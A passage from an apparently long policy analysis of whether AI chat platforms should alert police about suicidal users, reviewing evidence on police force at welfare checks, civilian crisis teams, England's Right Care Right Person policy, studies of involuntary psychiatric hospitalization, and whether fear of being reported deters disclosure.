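Those deaths have to be weighed against the lives that visits save. In the earlier ChatGPT example, a response saved one life for every 8,700 people it reached, on very generous assumptions. If that response were a police visit, fatal shootings would offset about two-thirds of the benefit at the highest estimate of the shooting risk and about 2% at the lowest. The risk is therefore a good reason not to send police to thousands of people on weak evidence, but it hardly justifies withholding help from someone who has already begun an attempt.

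### Force that people survive

Deaths are a small part of the harm. MindSite News' *Police Often Use Force on Black People* describes a two-year investigation with journalism students at Northwestern University, who asked the 100 largest American cities for records of mental health calls and police use of force. In 16 cities, they could match individual calls to uses of force. They found almost 5,000 incidents over about a decade in which a person survived police force. For every person police killed, 78 others survived such force.

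Some departments counted handcuffing or showing a Taser as force, while others recorded only more serious acts. The comparison is also uneven because the other incidents all began with a 911 call, but not all the deaths did. In California, serious injuries appear to be much closer in number to deaths. PPIC's *A Closer Look at Behavioral Health Crises and Police Responses* (2025) reports that police encounters of all kinds in the state seriously injured about 435 people and killed 150 in an average year from 2017 to 2023. Officers reported a mental health condition in about 30% of the serious injuries and usually over 40% of the deaths. That is roughly two serious injuries for each death among people with such conditions.

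The Post's database lists 2,053 people with signs of mental illness whom police shot dead in ten years, or about 205 a year. If the 16-city ratio held nationally, police would use non-fatal force on around 16,000 people in crisis each year, or about 1 for every 160 of 2.5 million mental health calls. The true figure may be higher. Undark's *When Police Shootings Don't Kill* cites an estimate by researchers in Illinois that, of all Americans who have contact with the police in a year, 1 in 50 experience force or the threat of it and 1 in 200 are injured.

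In one of MindSite News's cases, Kabira Yakini of Louisville, Kentucky, went on Facebook Live after a bad day in January 2024 and said she wished she and her children could leave this earth. She says she was venting. A viewer called 911. Yakini told the officers who came that she was fine and would go to hospital with her sister, who was on the way. An officer pushed through the door and threw her to the ground, and she hit her head. Police took her to hospital, and she was out by the next day. She says the encounter left her with depression.

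The officers could not be sure that she and her children were safe, and her words about the children were a fair reason to check. They had less reason to refuse an offer to go with her sister. Louisville already had a programme that sent clinicians instead of police, but Yakini later learned that the call about her did not qualify because a third party had made it. An alert from Meta or OpenAI would also be a third-party call, so a company that hopes its alerts will reach a city's crisis team should find out whether that team accepts third-party calls.

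### Racial differences

Police used this force disproportionately against Black people in nearly all the cities that recorded race. In Chicago, Black people are 27% of the population but were involved in two-thirds of the incidents. In Portland, they are 6% of the population but were involved in almost a fifth. In Cincinnati, by contrast, all 37 recorded incidents involved white people.

The rate of force per resident doesn't show how often police visits lead to force. Most of Chicago's mental health calls came from mainly Black neighbourhoods, so part of the gap there may reflect who gets a police visit. Researchers would need each group's rate of force per call to separate this from what officers do once they arrive. Either way, a company that prompts more police visits would probably expose Black users to more of the harm, and might do so even if its software were equally accurate for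 every group.

The pattern is different in the shooting data. In the study by Ward, Fix and colleagues, 15% of people shot in cases involving mental or behavioural health were Black, compared with 23% in other police shootings. Race was unknown for about a fifth of the first group and nearly a third of the second. The researchers suggest that Black Americans may have lower rates of psychiatric disorders, or journalists may be more likely to mention mental illness when the victim is white. If journalists do that, the data would undercount Black people whom police shot during a crisis.

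### Suicides while police are present

Some people die by suicide after officers arrive, and neither the Post's count nor the two studies of shootings includes them. Ward, Cepeda and colleagues excluded self-inflicted injuries. Officers may have come too late to prevent the death, or the person may have acted sooner because they saw a police car and feared what would happen next. A record of the death alone can't show which happened, but the 911 recording and the officers' camera footage sometimes could.

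Some people try to provoke officers into shooting them. News reports or police statements described 382 of the 2,454 people in the 2025 study (16%) this way, and 64% of those shootings were fatal. The label depends on a judgement about the person's intentions, often made by the force whose officer fired, and it can make a shooting look unavoidable. But if the judgement is correct in even some of these cases, sending armed officers to a suicidal person gives that person another way to die.

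### Countries where police rarely carry guns

The American figures for shootings don't apply to England and Wales, where most officers don't carry guns. Police there shot two people dead in the year to March 2024, in a population of about 60 million, according to the Independent Office for Police Conduct. American police kill nearly 1,000 people a year, a rate roughly 90 times as high. Even if both deaths in England and Wales had happened at welfare checks, the risk per visit would be tiny.

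The watchdog also recorded 24 deaths in or following police custody that year, and 68 apparent suicides soon after release. Most people in custody are there because of an arrest, so these figures mainly cover people other than those police visit out of concern. But police can also kill a person in crisis without using a gun. Kevin Clarke, a Black man with schizophrenia, died in London in 2018 after police restrained him, and an inquest jury found that the restraint contributed to his death.

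Australia shows that officers' guns are only part of the explanation. Its police routinely carry guns. *Who you gonna call?* reports that in New South Wales alone they attend an event involving mental health every nine minutes, which works out to about 58,000 a year. Yet the Australian Institute of Criminology counted only 105 fatal police shootings nationally over about two decades to 2011. Fewer Australians own guns, so officers have less reason to expect one when they arrive. In 85% of fatal police shootings of mentally ill Australians, the person had a weapon and did not follow police directions, according to a finding cited in *Who you gonna call?*

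The other harms of police wellness checks do carry over to other countries. Forced entry, restraint, detention, and the fear of all three depend more on what the law lets officers do than on the weapons they carry.

### Training officers and pairing them with clinicians

The oldest alternative is to send police officers who have been trained for mental health crises. Memphis created the first Crisis Intervention Team in 1988, after officers killed a man in a mental health crisis. Patrol officers who volunteer take about 40 hours of training in mental illness, de-escalation and local services, and dispatchers send them to crisis calls when they can. The model works best where officers can quickly hand a person over to a clinic that will not turn them away.

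Trained officers report more confidence and know more about mental illness, but the evidence that they behave differently is weaker. Sema Taheri's 2016 meta-analysis found no clear effect on arrests or on officers' safety. A 2019 review by Michael Rogers and colleagues found little published evidence that the training reduces injuries or deaths. Officers who volunteer for the training may also have been calmer to begin with, which would make it look more effective than it is.

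In co-response, a clinician goes with the officer. Zárate reports that one of the San José police's co-response teams handled 964 events in the first nine months of 2023, 0.4% of the total. The clinician can judge whether someone needs to go to hospital and check what care they already have, while the officer deals with any weapon. The clinician can also make the visit longer and less hurried. But the person at the door still sees a police officer, which may frighten them as much as if the officer had come alone.

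The best recent evidence on co-response concerns hospital detention. In 2025, Thomas Dee and colleagues reported on a programme that paired clinicians with police in four cities in San Mateo County, California. Involuntary psychiatric detentions fell by about 17% compared with what the researchers would have expected without the programme. Fewer people lost their liberty, but the study can't show whether any of those who avoided detention were less safe at home. That depends on what hospital care achieves for people at this level of risk, which the next section covers.

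A clinician or other civilian responder was present at 21 of the 2,454 shootings in the 2025 study, under 1%. Clinicians attend few calls, and many of their teams avoid the most dangerous ones, so they would be absent from most shootings even if they had no effect. This figure alone is therefore not evidence that they prevent shootings. A fair comparison would require data on how often they attend similar calls that end peacefully.

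### Civilian teams

Other cities send no officer unless the team asks for one. Denver launched Support Team Assisted Response (STAR) in June 2020 with a mental health clinician and a paramedic in a van. Dispatchers sent them to welfare checks and calls about people who were in distress or intoxicated, provided nobody had reported a weapon, a threat or violence. In the six-month pilot, the team answered 748 calls, and none ended in an arrest.

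Dee and Jaymes Pyne compared parts of Denver that STAR served with parts it didn't (*Science Advances*, 2022). Reports of the less serious offences STAR was meant to deal with, such as trespassing and public disorder, fell by 34% in the areas it served. They found no detectable rise in violent crime. Reports may have fallen partly because no officer was there to write them, but even then the person was spared a criminal charge.

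A 2025 working paper by Jonathan Davis and colleagues also found benefits from CAHOOTS, the civilian programme in Eugene, Oregon, that inspired STAR. Sending its teams made an arrest less likely and increased access to medical care. The service ended in Eugene in April 2025 after more than three decades, partly because of money problems. A company whose alerts depended on such a team would need to keep checking that it was still operating.

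These programmes handle the calls that dispatchers think are safe. But of the people police shot in cases involving mental or behavioural health, 55% had a gun or replica gun and 25% had a knife. STAR would not have gone to most of those calls if the dispatcher had known about the weapon. Damian Daniels would probably also have been ineligible once anyone mentioned his holstered gun. Civilian teams could therefore spare many people an arrest or a frightening visit while preventing only a small share of police shootings.

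Several practical limits matter for alerts from software:

- Some teams don't enter private homes, or wait for police to clear them first, as Zárate found in interviews with other cities. About half of the 2,454 shootings happened in private homes.
- Many teams don't work at night. Albuquerque's mobile team didn't run around the clock as of 2023, so police still answered many of its mental health calls.
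- San José considers lower-priority calls the best candidates for civilian teams, but most of its welfare checks are in the second-highest category. An alert that says a person is at imminent risk would probably rank at least that high.

Civilian responders also face some danger. In Tucson, a man kidnapped two crisis social workers who had come to check on him, according to Police Magazine. In response, the city's police tried to put mental health professionals in the call centre to help decide who should go. The cities that Zárate's staff interviewed had few safety concerns about sending civilians to welfare checks, although they had screened the calls first.

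Cities could send responders other than police to many more calls. The Vera Institute of Justice, which favours reducing the role of police, estimated that unarmed teams could answer 19% of 911 calls in the nine cities it studied. Its *What 911 Data Says About Community Needs in New York City* identified more than a million calls assigned to the city's police in 2025 that might suit another response. These figures describe the kinds of calls people make and don't show what would happen to callers if someone else came.

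### Do these teams prevent suicides?

A programme can reduce arrests without changing the number of suicide deaths. The Denver study measured reported crime, the Eugene study arrests and medical care, and the San Mateo study detentions. None shows how many of the people the teams visited were alive a year later.

Part of the reason is that studies need very large groups to detect a change in suicide deaths. Suppose 1% of the suicidal people a team visits would otherwise die by suicide within a year, which is between the rates in the earlier table for people leaving psychiatric hospital and for people treated for self-harm. Detecting a fall of one-tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, would take roughly 150,000 people in each group. Detecting a halving would still take nearly 5,000. STAR's first six months included 748 calls of all kinds, so a single city would need many years of data, and several cities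 would have to combine theirs.

The most relevant evidence on suicide comes from health services in England and Wales. David While and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2012) compared suicide rates among mental health patients before and after local services adopted reforms. The introduction of 24-hour crisis care was associated with the largest fall, from about 11.4 to 9.3 suicides a year per 10,000 patients. Services that introduced crisis teams may also have been improving in other ways, and these teams mostly treat people whom a clinician has already seen. Still, the result suggests that a team that keeps treating someone after the first night could save lives, though a van crew that visits only once may not.

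Given that distinction, police or civilians could make the first contact and a health team could visit over the following weeks. Researchers could then randomly assign who is offered follow-up without delaying any emergency response. Such a trial would need many thousands of people to measure an effect on deaths, but repeat attempts and hospital visits are common enough to study sooner.

### When police decline to go

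England has told police to turn down many of these calls, which goes further than adding alternatives. Humberside Police, in north-east England, began a policy called Right Care, Right Person in 2020. In July 2023 the government, the police and the National Health Service signed a national agreement based on it, and London's Metropolitan Police adopted it that November.

Under the agreement, police attend a health or welfare call if they need to investigate a crime or if there is a real and immediate risk of death or serious harm. Otherwise the call handler refers the caller to an ambulance, a mental health team or social services. The threshold is close to the one English law already sets for entering a home without a warrant. A person who is about to attempt suicide should still get a police response. The difficult calls are those where the handler has to decide whether the danger is immediate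 from a worried relative's account or a screenshot.

Supporters of the policy argue that police were doing work they had neither the training nor the legal powers to do, and that an officer at the door can make someone in distress feel like a criminal. Humberside reported about 500 fewer deployments a month and more than 1,100 hours of officers' time saved. Ministers said the national policy could save a million hours a year. These figures are useful measures of police workload, but they don't show whether anyone else visited the people whose calls police declined, and some may have had no visit if the ambulance service had no crew to send.

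Humberside's suicide figures couldn't show whether the policy causes or prevents deaths either. The area has about 930,000 residents and, at England's usual rate, would have around 100 suicides a year. Chance alone could easily change that number by ten from one year to the next. If one in every 1,000 declined visits would have prevented a suicide, the policy would cause about six extra deaths a year, too few to distinguish from chance variation in the total. The same would be true if better care from health teams saved six people a year.

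Coroners look at individual deaths instead. When a coroner in England and Wales believes action could prevent further deaths, they must send a report to whoever has the power to act, and that body must reply within 56 days. Coroners have raised Right Care, Right Person in several of these reports, after someone died and police had declined to attend. One danger is that police and ambulance staff each believe the other service is responsible. Another is that an ambulance crew reaches a locked door, which it generally has no legal power to force, and loses time because it has to call the police anyway.

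These warnings are serious and show how a declined call can end in a death. They don't show how often that happens, because inquests don't cover people who got better care from a nurse than they would have from a constable. To estimate the policy's effect, forces would have to link every declined call to later deaths and hospital visits, then compare the results with similar calls in places that adopted the policy later. That comparison is possible because England's police forces adopted the policy at different times.

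English police almost never shoot anyone at a welfare check, so when they decline a visit, they do little to reduce the risk of killing someone. They do avoid some coercion and free officers for other emergencies. In the United States, a similar policy would also prevent some shootings, but fewer places have a 24-hour health team that could go instead.

Under the policy, a platform's alert to police may not lead to a visit. If Dana had posted from her rented room in Leeds, a call handler might reasonably have judged that "You'd all be better off without me" did not indicate an immediate risk to life. The company's reviewer would then need to know that police had declined, and would need someone else to contact that night.

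## Does involuntary hospital care prevent suicide?

If police take Dana to hospital, a doctor must decide whether to keep her against her will. Researchers have struggled to find out whether involuntary holds do more good than harm, because doctors choose whom to hold.

### Why death rates after discharge mislead

People discharged from involuntary psychiatric care die by suicide at a very high rate. *Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care* (Grossmann, Johansson and colleagues, 2025) followed all 72,275 people who left such care in Sweden from 2010 to 2020. Over a median of 4.4 years, 2,104 of them (2.9%) died by suicide. The rate was highest in the first month after discharge, when about 1 in 400 died by suicide, roughly 200 times the rate in the general population.

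These figures don't show that hospital caused the deaths, because doctors hold the people they think are in most danger, and this group would probably have had a high death rate anyway. Suppose 4% of the people a hospital holds would have died within a year if released, and the hold halves that to 2%. If 1% of the people it sends home die within a year, the held patients will still have twice the death rate of those sent home, even though the hold halved their risk.

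Comparing involuntary patients with other psychiatric patients only partly solves this problem. In the first month after discharge, involuntary patients had about the same suicide rate as psychiatric inpatients in general, but over five years their rate was 57% higher. Grossmann and colleagues state that their descriptive study can't establish cause, and they treat involuntary care mainly as a marker of severe illness. They don't conclude from the similar early rates that involuntary care protects people who started out in more danger, or from the later gap that it does lasting harm.

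The Swedish patients also differ from many of the people a platform might flag. Involuntary care in Sweden requires a severe mental disorder and an essential need for care, but not danger to self or others. About a third of the patients had schizophrenia or a related disorder.

Studies that follow the same patients over time can make hospital care look more effective than it is. Giacco and Priebe (2016), in *Suicidality and Hostility following Involuntary Hospital Treatment*, pooled data on 2,790 involuntary patients in 11 European countries. Within a week of admission, interviewers rated 13.9% of them as at least moderately suicidal. A month later the figure was 5.0%. But like people flagged online, these patients had probably been at their worst, so some might have improved without hospital care, and the study had no comparison group to test this. More than half of the eligible patients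 didn't take part, and about a quarter of participants were missing a month later.

### How the Allegheny County study works

A randomized trial of involuntary hospital care would be unethical because it would mean randomly turning away people who may be about to die. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) instead uses the nearly random assignment of doctors to patients in emergency departments in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

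A relative, police officer or clinician can start the process of taking someone to an emergency department for evaluation. A doctor must examine the person within two hours and can then order a hold of up to five days, which a court can extend. When doctors finish with one patient, they take the most urgent case on the list, so patients have little influence over which doctor they see.

The doctors varied widely in how often they hospitalized the people they evaluated, from 64% of the time near the bottom of the range to 93% near the top. One doctor might therefore hold a patient whom a colleague on the same shift would have sent home.

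For each patient, Emanuel and colleagues measured the doctor's tendency to hospitalize using only that doctor's other patients. They compared doctors only with colleagues who worked in the same hospital, in the same month and at the same time of day. They then compared outcomes for the patients of doctors with higher and lower tendencies. If doctors were assigned by chance, these patients were alike on average when they arrived, so later differences should come from the doctors' decisions.

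The results imply that, for every 1,000 patients seen, a doctor whose tendency to hospitalize is 10 percentage points above average sends about 83 more to hospital than an average doctor does, and about 0.8 more die by suicide or overdose within three months. Each additional hospitalization therefore raises the risk of such a death by about 1 percentage point (0.8 ÷ 83).

This estimate applies only to judgement-call cases, the approximately 43% of evaluated people whom some doctors would hospitalize and others would release. People whom every doctor would hospitalize are admitted no matter who is on duty, so comparing doctors can't measure how hospitalization affects them.

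The method depends on patients being assigned to doctors almost at random. The researchers therefore studied only first evaluations, because hospitals sometimes send returning patients to a doctor who knows them. They also left out children and people over 64, whose families often have more say. That left 16,630 evaluations by 424 doctors between June 2014 and the end of 2023. Patients' characteristics helped predict whether a doctor would hospitalize them, but not whether they would see a strict or lenient doctor, which is consistent with near-random assignment.

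The method also assumes that the doctor affects the patient only through the decision to hospitalize. This assumption is more plausible because other staff treat patients on the ward and a court decides on longer stays. But doctors who often send people home might also be better at making a safety plan or finding a relative to stay the night, which would make hospitalization look worse than it is. The researchers acknowledge that no test can rule out this kind of problem.

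### What happened to judgement-call patients

The table shows the main estimates for judgement-call cases. The confidence intervals follow from the standard errors in the paper.

| Outcome | Without hospitalization | Change with hospitalization | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or overdose within three months | 1.1% | +1.0 points | +0.2 to +1.8 |
| Violent-crime charge within three months | 3.3% | +2.6 points | +0.4 to +4.8 |
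| Earnings in the following quarter | $1,253 | −$1,128 | −$2,092 to −$164 |
| Shelter stay within a month, among people with none in the past year | 1.2% | +1.5 points | −0.1 to +3.1 |
| Use of outpatient care, among patients on Medicaid | 47% | +2.8 points | −9.5 to +15.1 |

Hospitalization nearly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose, from 1.1% to 2.1%, though the true risk with hospitalization could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3% to 2.9%. Over 12 months, the estimated increase was 2.4 percentage points. The researchers calculate that this would mean about 17 additional deaths a year in the county among people evaluated for the first time, with a plausible range of about 3 to 31.

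The estimate is uncertain partly because deaths were rare. Of the 3,721 people whom doctors released, about 0.4%, or roughly 15, died by suicide or overdose within three months. The 1.1% in the table is higher because it is an estimate for judgement-call patients, whom the researchers can't identify individually. All 19 of their alternative analyses showed an increase in deaths, but six were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In one of those six, which counted deaths whether or not the person had spent time in jail, the increase was 0.7 percentage points.

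The researchers counted suicides and accidental overdoses together, which is a more serious limitation for this topic. If hospitalization prevented some suicides but led to a larger number of overdoses, the total would still rise. Overdoses could increase if patients lost their tolerance for drugs during their stay. The researchers found little support for lost tolerance as an explanation, since the deaths built up over several months instead of peaking just after release, and also increased among people with no diagnosed drug problem. But without separate figures for suicide, the study can't show that hospitalization increased it.

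Lost work may explain part of the harm. About 56% of the patients had worked in the previous year, and many employers treat several days of unexplained absence as quitting. The estimated fall of $1,128 is close to the average amount judgement-call patients would otherwise have earned in the quarter, counting those without a job as earning zero. But the interval around this estimate is very wide, and the researchers could match earnings records for fewer than half of the patients. They found no significant drop in earnings among people who stayed five days or less, so a 72-hour hold in California might reduce Dana's income less.

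The evidence on housing is weaker, because the confidence interval for the effect on shelter stays includes zero. Hospitalization also did not clearly increase outpatient care or the use of prescribed medication, so any benefit from inpatient treatment may have faded after discharge.

### How far the Allegheny result reaches

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York published the study in July 2025 as a staff report of preliminary findings. MindSite News' *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good* includes comments from experts who had not worked on it. Awais Aftab, a psychiatrist at Case Western Reserve University, didn't believe the findings at first and looked for a flaw or a hidden difference between the patients, but found neither. Morgan Shields, who studies the quality of psychiatric inpatient care, called the paper "a huge contribution" but said it can't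 show how much of the harm comes from force, disruption or conditions on the ward.

The headline of that article goes further than the evidence. The researchers warn in their *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for "A Danger to Self and Others"* that it would be incorrect to conclude that all involuntary hospitalizations do more harm than good. Pim Welle, also chief data scientist at the county's human services department, told MindSite News that abolishing these holds would be "a tragic conclusion." He thinks doctors should use them less often in uncertain cases. In its response, Allegheny County DHS (2025) said it was working with hospitals to re-examine how they train doctors for these evaluations, and was opening an overnight respite house with staff who have recovered from mental health crises.

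The result may not apply in places where doctors hospitalize fewer people. Allegheny County's doctors held 78% of those they evaluated. Emanuel and colleagues report that a former involuntary patient shot and killed two people at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital two years before the study period, and they believe this made doctors more cautious. Where doctors hold only the most severe cases, the patients they disagree about will be sicker and may benefit more.

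### Veterans who had just attempted suicide

Some of the most encouraging evidence for hospital care comes from a study of American veterans by Ross and colleagues (JAMA Psychiatry, 2024). It analysed 196,610 visits to emergency departments and urgent care clinics by suicidal veterans (Sahai-Siddiqui, 2025, *Does Psychiatric Hospitalization Prevent Suicide Attempts?*). According to *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, a 2026 review, veterans who had attempted suicide within the past day had a lower risk of another attempt over the next 12 months if they were admitted to hospital. The review reports no such reduction among veterans who had made an attempt two to seven days earlier or had only thought about suicide.

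Ross and colleagues estimated that hospitalization was associated with a lower risk of suicide attempts in 20% to 40% of patients and a higher risk in up to 40%, HMP Global Learning Network reports. They used machine learning to estimate which patients would do better in hospital. If doctors followed the resulting rule, suicide attempts might fall by 16% and hospitalizations by 13%, according to U.S. Medicine, but nobody has shown that patients do better when doctors follow it.

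The veterans' study is weaker evidence of causation than the Allegheny study because it relies on medical records to account for differences between patients. A doctor may notice things that never get into a record, such as a flat voice or a brother willing to stay the night. If doctors hospitalized the veterans in most danger, the study would tend to underestimate any benefit. That would make the lower risk it found after a very recent attempt more convincing, and would mean that hospitalization might have helped some veterans for whom it found no benefit. The study covered psychiatric hospitalization in general, so it can't show the effect of compulsion itself.

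The evidence on people who have harmed themselves is mixed. Emanuel and colleagues cite a 2022 study of Californians who came to emergency departments after self-harm (Goldman-Mellor et al.). The study used similar adjustments and found "no clear evidence that hospitalization reduces suicide risk".

In the veterans' study, the benefit appeared only among people who had attempted suicide in the previous day, not among those with suicidal thoughts alone. Most people flagged by software have not just made an attempt, so the benefit may not extend to them.

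### Crime, work and readmission in Denmark

*Psychiatric hospital admission and later crime, mental health, and labor market outcomes* (Landersø and Fallesen, 2020) also used differences in admission that were close to random. The study covered 24,277 Danes aged 18 to 45 who first contacted a psychiatric hospital between 1999 and 2001. People who arrived after a quiet week were more likely to be admitted than people who arrived after a busy one. The chance of admission differed by about 17 percentage points between a hospital's busiest and quietest weeks.

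This design can support a causal claim if crowding at a hospital affected patients only by changing whether they were admitted. Patients who came after quiet and busy weeks were similar in almost every way the researchers could check. But crowding affected admissions only just strongly enough for the method to be reliable, so the size of the results is uncertain.

Admission reduced property crime and other offences, but not violence, in the first few months, apparently in part because patients had less opportunity to offend on a ward. This is still a much better result than the rise in violent-crime charges in Allegheny County. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two groups of patients had different alternatives to hospital and different lengths of stay, with the Danes staying an average of 39 days.

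The employment results were closer to those in Pittsburgh, with admission reducing employment three years later by about 20 percentage points. Landersø and Fallesen think this happened largely because a psychiatric admission helps people qualify for disability benefits. Leaving work with a pension could cause less hardship than losing a job without warning, and for some patients it may have been a relief. Admission also raised the chance of readmission within three months by about 21 percentage points.

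The study shows that a hospital stay can change someone's life for years. But it didn't measure suicide or separate involuntary from voluntary admissions, so it can't show whether involuntary care prevents suicide.

### Does feeling coerced lead to later attempts?

The use of force could itself make hospital care less effective. Emanuel and colleagues cite research by Jordan and McNiel (2020), who followed 905 American psychiatric inpatients for a year after discharge. Two-thirds (67%) felt coerced into hospital, and 19% of all the patients later attempted suicide. Those who had felt coerced were more likely to do so, even after the researchers adjusted for known risk factors and other differences between the patients.

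This association has several possible explanations. Coercion may leave people more hopeless or ashamed. Or people who are already hopeless may be more likely both to feel coerced when admitted and to attempt suicide later. Feeling coerced also differs from being under a legal hold, since someone may agree to go to hospital under pressure from police, as the woman in Ohio did.

If coercion does raise the risk of suicide, one likely reason is that patients abandon their treatment. *Perceived Coercion at Hospital Admission and Adherence to Mental Health Treatment* followed 825 patients whose hospitals had prescribed outpatient treatment, and found that those who had felt more coerced were no less likely to keep to it. This finding doesn't rule out other kinds of harm, because patients can keep taking their medication and still resent how they came to be prescribed it.

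### Why judgement-call cases matter for automated alarms

Doctors outside Pittsburgh also disagree about whom to hold. Lavie, Lee and Jacobson (2026), in *Identifying psychiatrist characteristics associated with likelihood of recommending involuntary hospitalization for patients*, gave written cases to 246 American psychiatrists and trainees. In two cases designed to be clear, all of them chose to admit one patient and all but one chose to discharge the other. In five harder cases, they chose admission 48% of the time on average, but some admitted nobody and others admitted everyone. Years of experience made no difference. Those who believed more strongly that hospitalization benefits patients, or that doctors should decide on a patient's behalf, were more likely to admit. Only 31% of those contacted gave usable answers, and decisions on paper may differ from decisions about real patients.

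An automated alarm is likely to bring in many people whom doctors would disagree about. Some would not otherwise have seen a clinician that night, because no relative, friend or police officer had been worried enough to act. Doctors would send some of them straight home. In Allegheny County, about 59% of the judgement-call patients had a reported suicide attempt. A person flagged only for what they wrote may benefit less from hospital than those patients and be harmed as much.

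Aftab told MindSite News that fear of liability leads doctors to hold people when in doubt. A company's written warning that a patient is at imminent risk may make it even harder for a doctor to send the patient home, especially if the doctor doesn't know how often the company's alerts are wrong. Companies could reduce this pressure by reporting what the person wrote and how accurate the alerts are, not just a conclusion.

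There is little evidence on what happens when an alarm causes an evaluation that would not otherwise have happened. Emanuel and colleagues tried to measure the effect of an evaluation using another difference between officials, how often they approve requests. In Allegheny County, relatives who want someone evaluated must first call a county delegate. Some delegates approve 73% of requests and others 95%, and callers reach them more or less at random. The researchers estimated that an evaluation raised the three-month risk of death by suicide or overdose by 0.6 percentage points, but the interval runs from a fall of 2.3 points to a rise of 3.5, so the effect could be a large benefit, a large harm or nothing. A company setting its threshold for calling the police faces much the same choice as these delegates.

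### What hospital may do for the clearest cases

The Allegheny study does not estimate how hospitalization affects people whom every doctor would hospitalize. Hospitalization could save enough of them to outweigh the harm to other patients. Doctors hospitalized about 780 of every 1,000 people evaluated. About 430 of the 1,000 were judgement calls, whom some doctors would hospitalize and others would not, so between 350 and 570 must have been people whom every doctor would hospitalize. The remaining 210 to 430 hospitalized patients were judgement calls. If hospitalization raised their risk of death by 1 percentage point, it led to about two to four deaths among them.

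To make up for those deaths, hospital care would have to lower the three-month risk among the clearest cases by roughly 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points. That is a large effect, but it isn't implausible for people who would otherwise have gone home and made another attempt that night. Constant supervision could protect them during the hours when they are most likely to act, and the veterans' results fit this possibility. Nobody has measured the effect conclusively, and if an alarm system brought in fewer clear cases, hospital care would have to help each of them more.

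Researchers can't ethically withhold hospital care at random from people every doctor considers in grave danger. Randomizing judgement-call patients is easier to justify, because qualified doctors already disagree about what to do. A trial could assign them to a hospital stay or to a strong alternative, such as a staffed respite house followed by daily visits. In Allegheny County, the people doctors released usually got only a referral to outpatient care, and the study estimates that about half of the judgement-call patients on Medicaid would not have used any. Better care after release might save some of the people doctors now send home, and would give doctors a safer option for those they now hold because they are unsure.

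## Do people stop asking for help when they fear being reported?

Crisis lines send help without the caller's consent on fewer than 1 call in 100, but anyone thinking of calling may know that it happens. Some people may hide suicidal thoughts or avoid the service because they fear being reported, which is called the deterrence effect.

### How a small fall in disclosure could cancel the benefit

Suppose a million people a year tell a chatbot that they are thinking about suicide. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The company starts sending alerts about 10,000 of them, and every 1,000 alerts prevent one death, so the alerts save 10 lives a year. Suppose also that talking openly to the chatbot prevents one death for every 2,000 people who do it, perhaps because the conversation persuades some of them to call a friend or see a doctor. Anyone who stops disclosing these thoughts after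 hearing about the alerts loses that protection.

| People who stop disclosing | Lives saved by alerts | Lives lost through silence | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 saved |
| 1% (10,000) | 10 | 5 | 5 saved |
| 2% (20,000) | 10 | 10 | None |
| 5% (50,000) | 10 | 25 | 15 lost |

The fall in disclosure that cancels the benefit is:

Break-even fall = share of disclosers who trigger an alert × (deaths prevented per alert ÷ deaths prevented per disclosure)

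Here that is 1% × (1/1,000 ÷ 1/2,000), or 2%. The table slightly overstates the alerts' benefit, because it assumes that an alert would have saved none of the people who stop asking for help. If the people in most danger are the most likely to hide it, the alerts would save fewer than 10 lives.

Other assumptions favour alerts. If one death were prevented for every 100 alerts, disclosure would have to fall by 20% to cancel the benefit. If talking to a chatbot about suicide protects nobody, people who stop doing so lose only the chance of an alert. Some people might disclose more if they knew that someone would come. Nobody seems to have measured how many deaths an alert or a disclosure to a chatbot prevents, so the useful evidence so far is about how many people, if any, stop disclosing.

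### What people say they fear

Polls are the weakest evidence, because people can worry about a service and still use it. In an April 2023 poll for Pew Charitable Trusts (2023), Ipsos asked 5,052 American adults what might concern them about using 988 for themselves or someone they knew. Police concerned 41%, forced hospital care 40%, and jail 23%. More ordinary worries were nearly as common. The call might not stay private, according to 37%, while 36% feared a bill they couldn't pay and 34% doubted that the staff could handle the problem.

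Almost all of these people were answering about a service they had never used. Only 18% had heard of 988, and of those, 5% had used it or knew someone who had. Ipsos also gave respondents a list of possible concerns, which may have suggested some they didn't already have. Just before seeing the list, 72% had said they would be highly or somewhat likely to contact 988 if they or someone they knew needed help. So at least 13% worried about police but had also said they would be likely to contact 988.

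People may object more to police than to intervention itself. When Ipsos (2024) asked what someone in a mental health or suicide crisis should receive, 86% chose a mental health response and 12% a police response, almost the same as in 2022. But respondents had only those two options, and the question didn't mention consent.

### What crisis line users report

Trans Lifeline studied people who had been through a mental health crisis, using 210 survey responses and 26 interviews. Its researchers first shared the survey by email, text and social media, offering a $40 gift card. This attracted many fraudulent responses, and they discarded 171 of the first 295. They then sent the survey only through people they knew, and limited this second round to people of colour. About half of the final sample were transgender, and four-fifths were under 36. The survey's percentages therefore can't represent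 crisis line users in general.

Of the 86 people who had reached a crisis line, 55 (64%) found it helpful. Emergency responders came in 17 cases, with the caller's consent in 11. Of those 17 people, 11 called the response helpful and 12 called it harmful, so at least six said both. A single question about satisfaction would miss that people can be glad of the help but hurt by the way it was delivered. Five of the 17 reported a trauma reaction, such as flashbacks or becoming more fearful of others.

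Transgender people reported the most harm. Five of the seven who had an emergency response called it very harmful, compared with one of the other ten. All four people who reported discrimination by police or other responders were transgender. Chance would rarely produce gaps that large in any one comparison, but the survey allows dozens of comparisons among the same 17 people, and its recruiting may have favoured people with bad experiences. The differences are a good reason to study this group properly, but they can't show how much more harm it suffers.

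The Pew Charitable Trusts poll had a far better sample, but only about 50 of its respondents (1%) described themselves as transgender, so any percentage for them would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The evidence on race is also thin, because only six people of colour in the Trans Lifeline survey had an emergency response after calling a crisis line. Black Americans have reason to be more afraid of a visit, given the racial differences in police use of force, but that doesn't show whether the fear keeps more of them from disclosing.

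### Hiding suicidal thoughts from clinicians

Many patients hide suicidal thoughts even from people whose job is to help, according to the headline of Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It*. They may fear being reported or feel ashamed, and Speaking of Suicide (2025) notes that some people stay silent because they don't want anyone to stop them. Promising not to call the police probably wouldn't persuade those people to talk, and they may be in the most danger.

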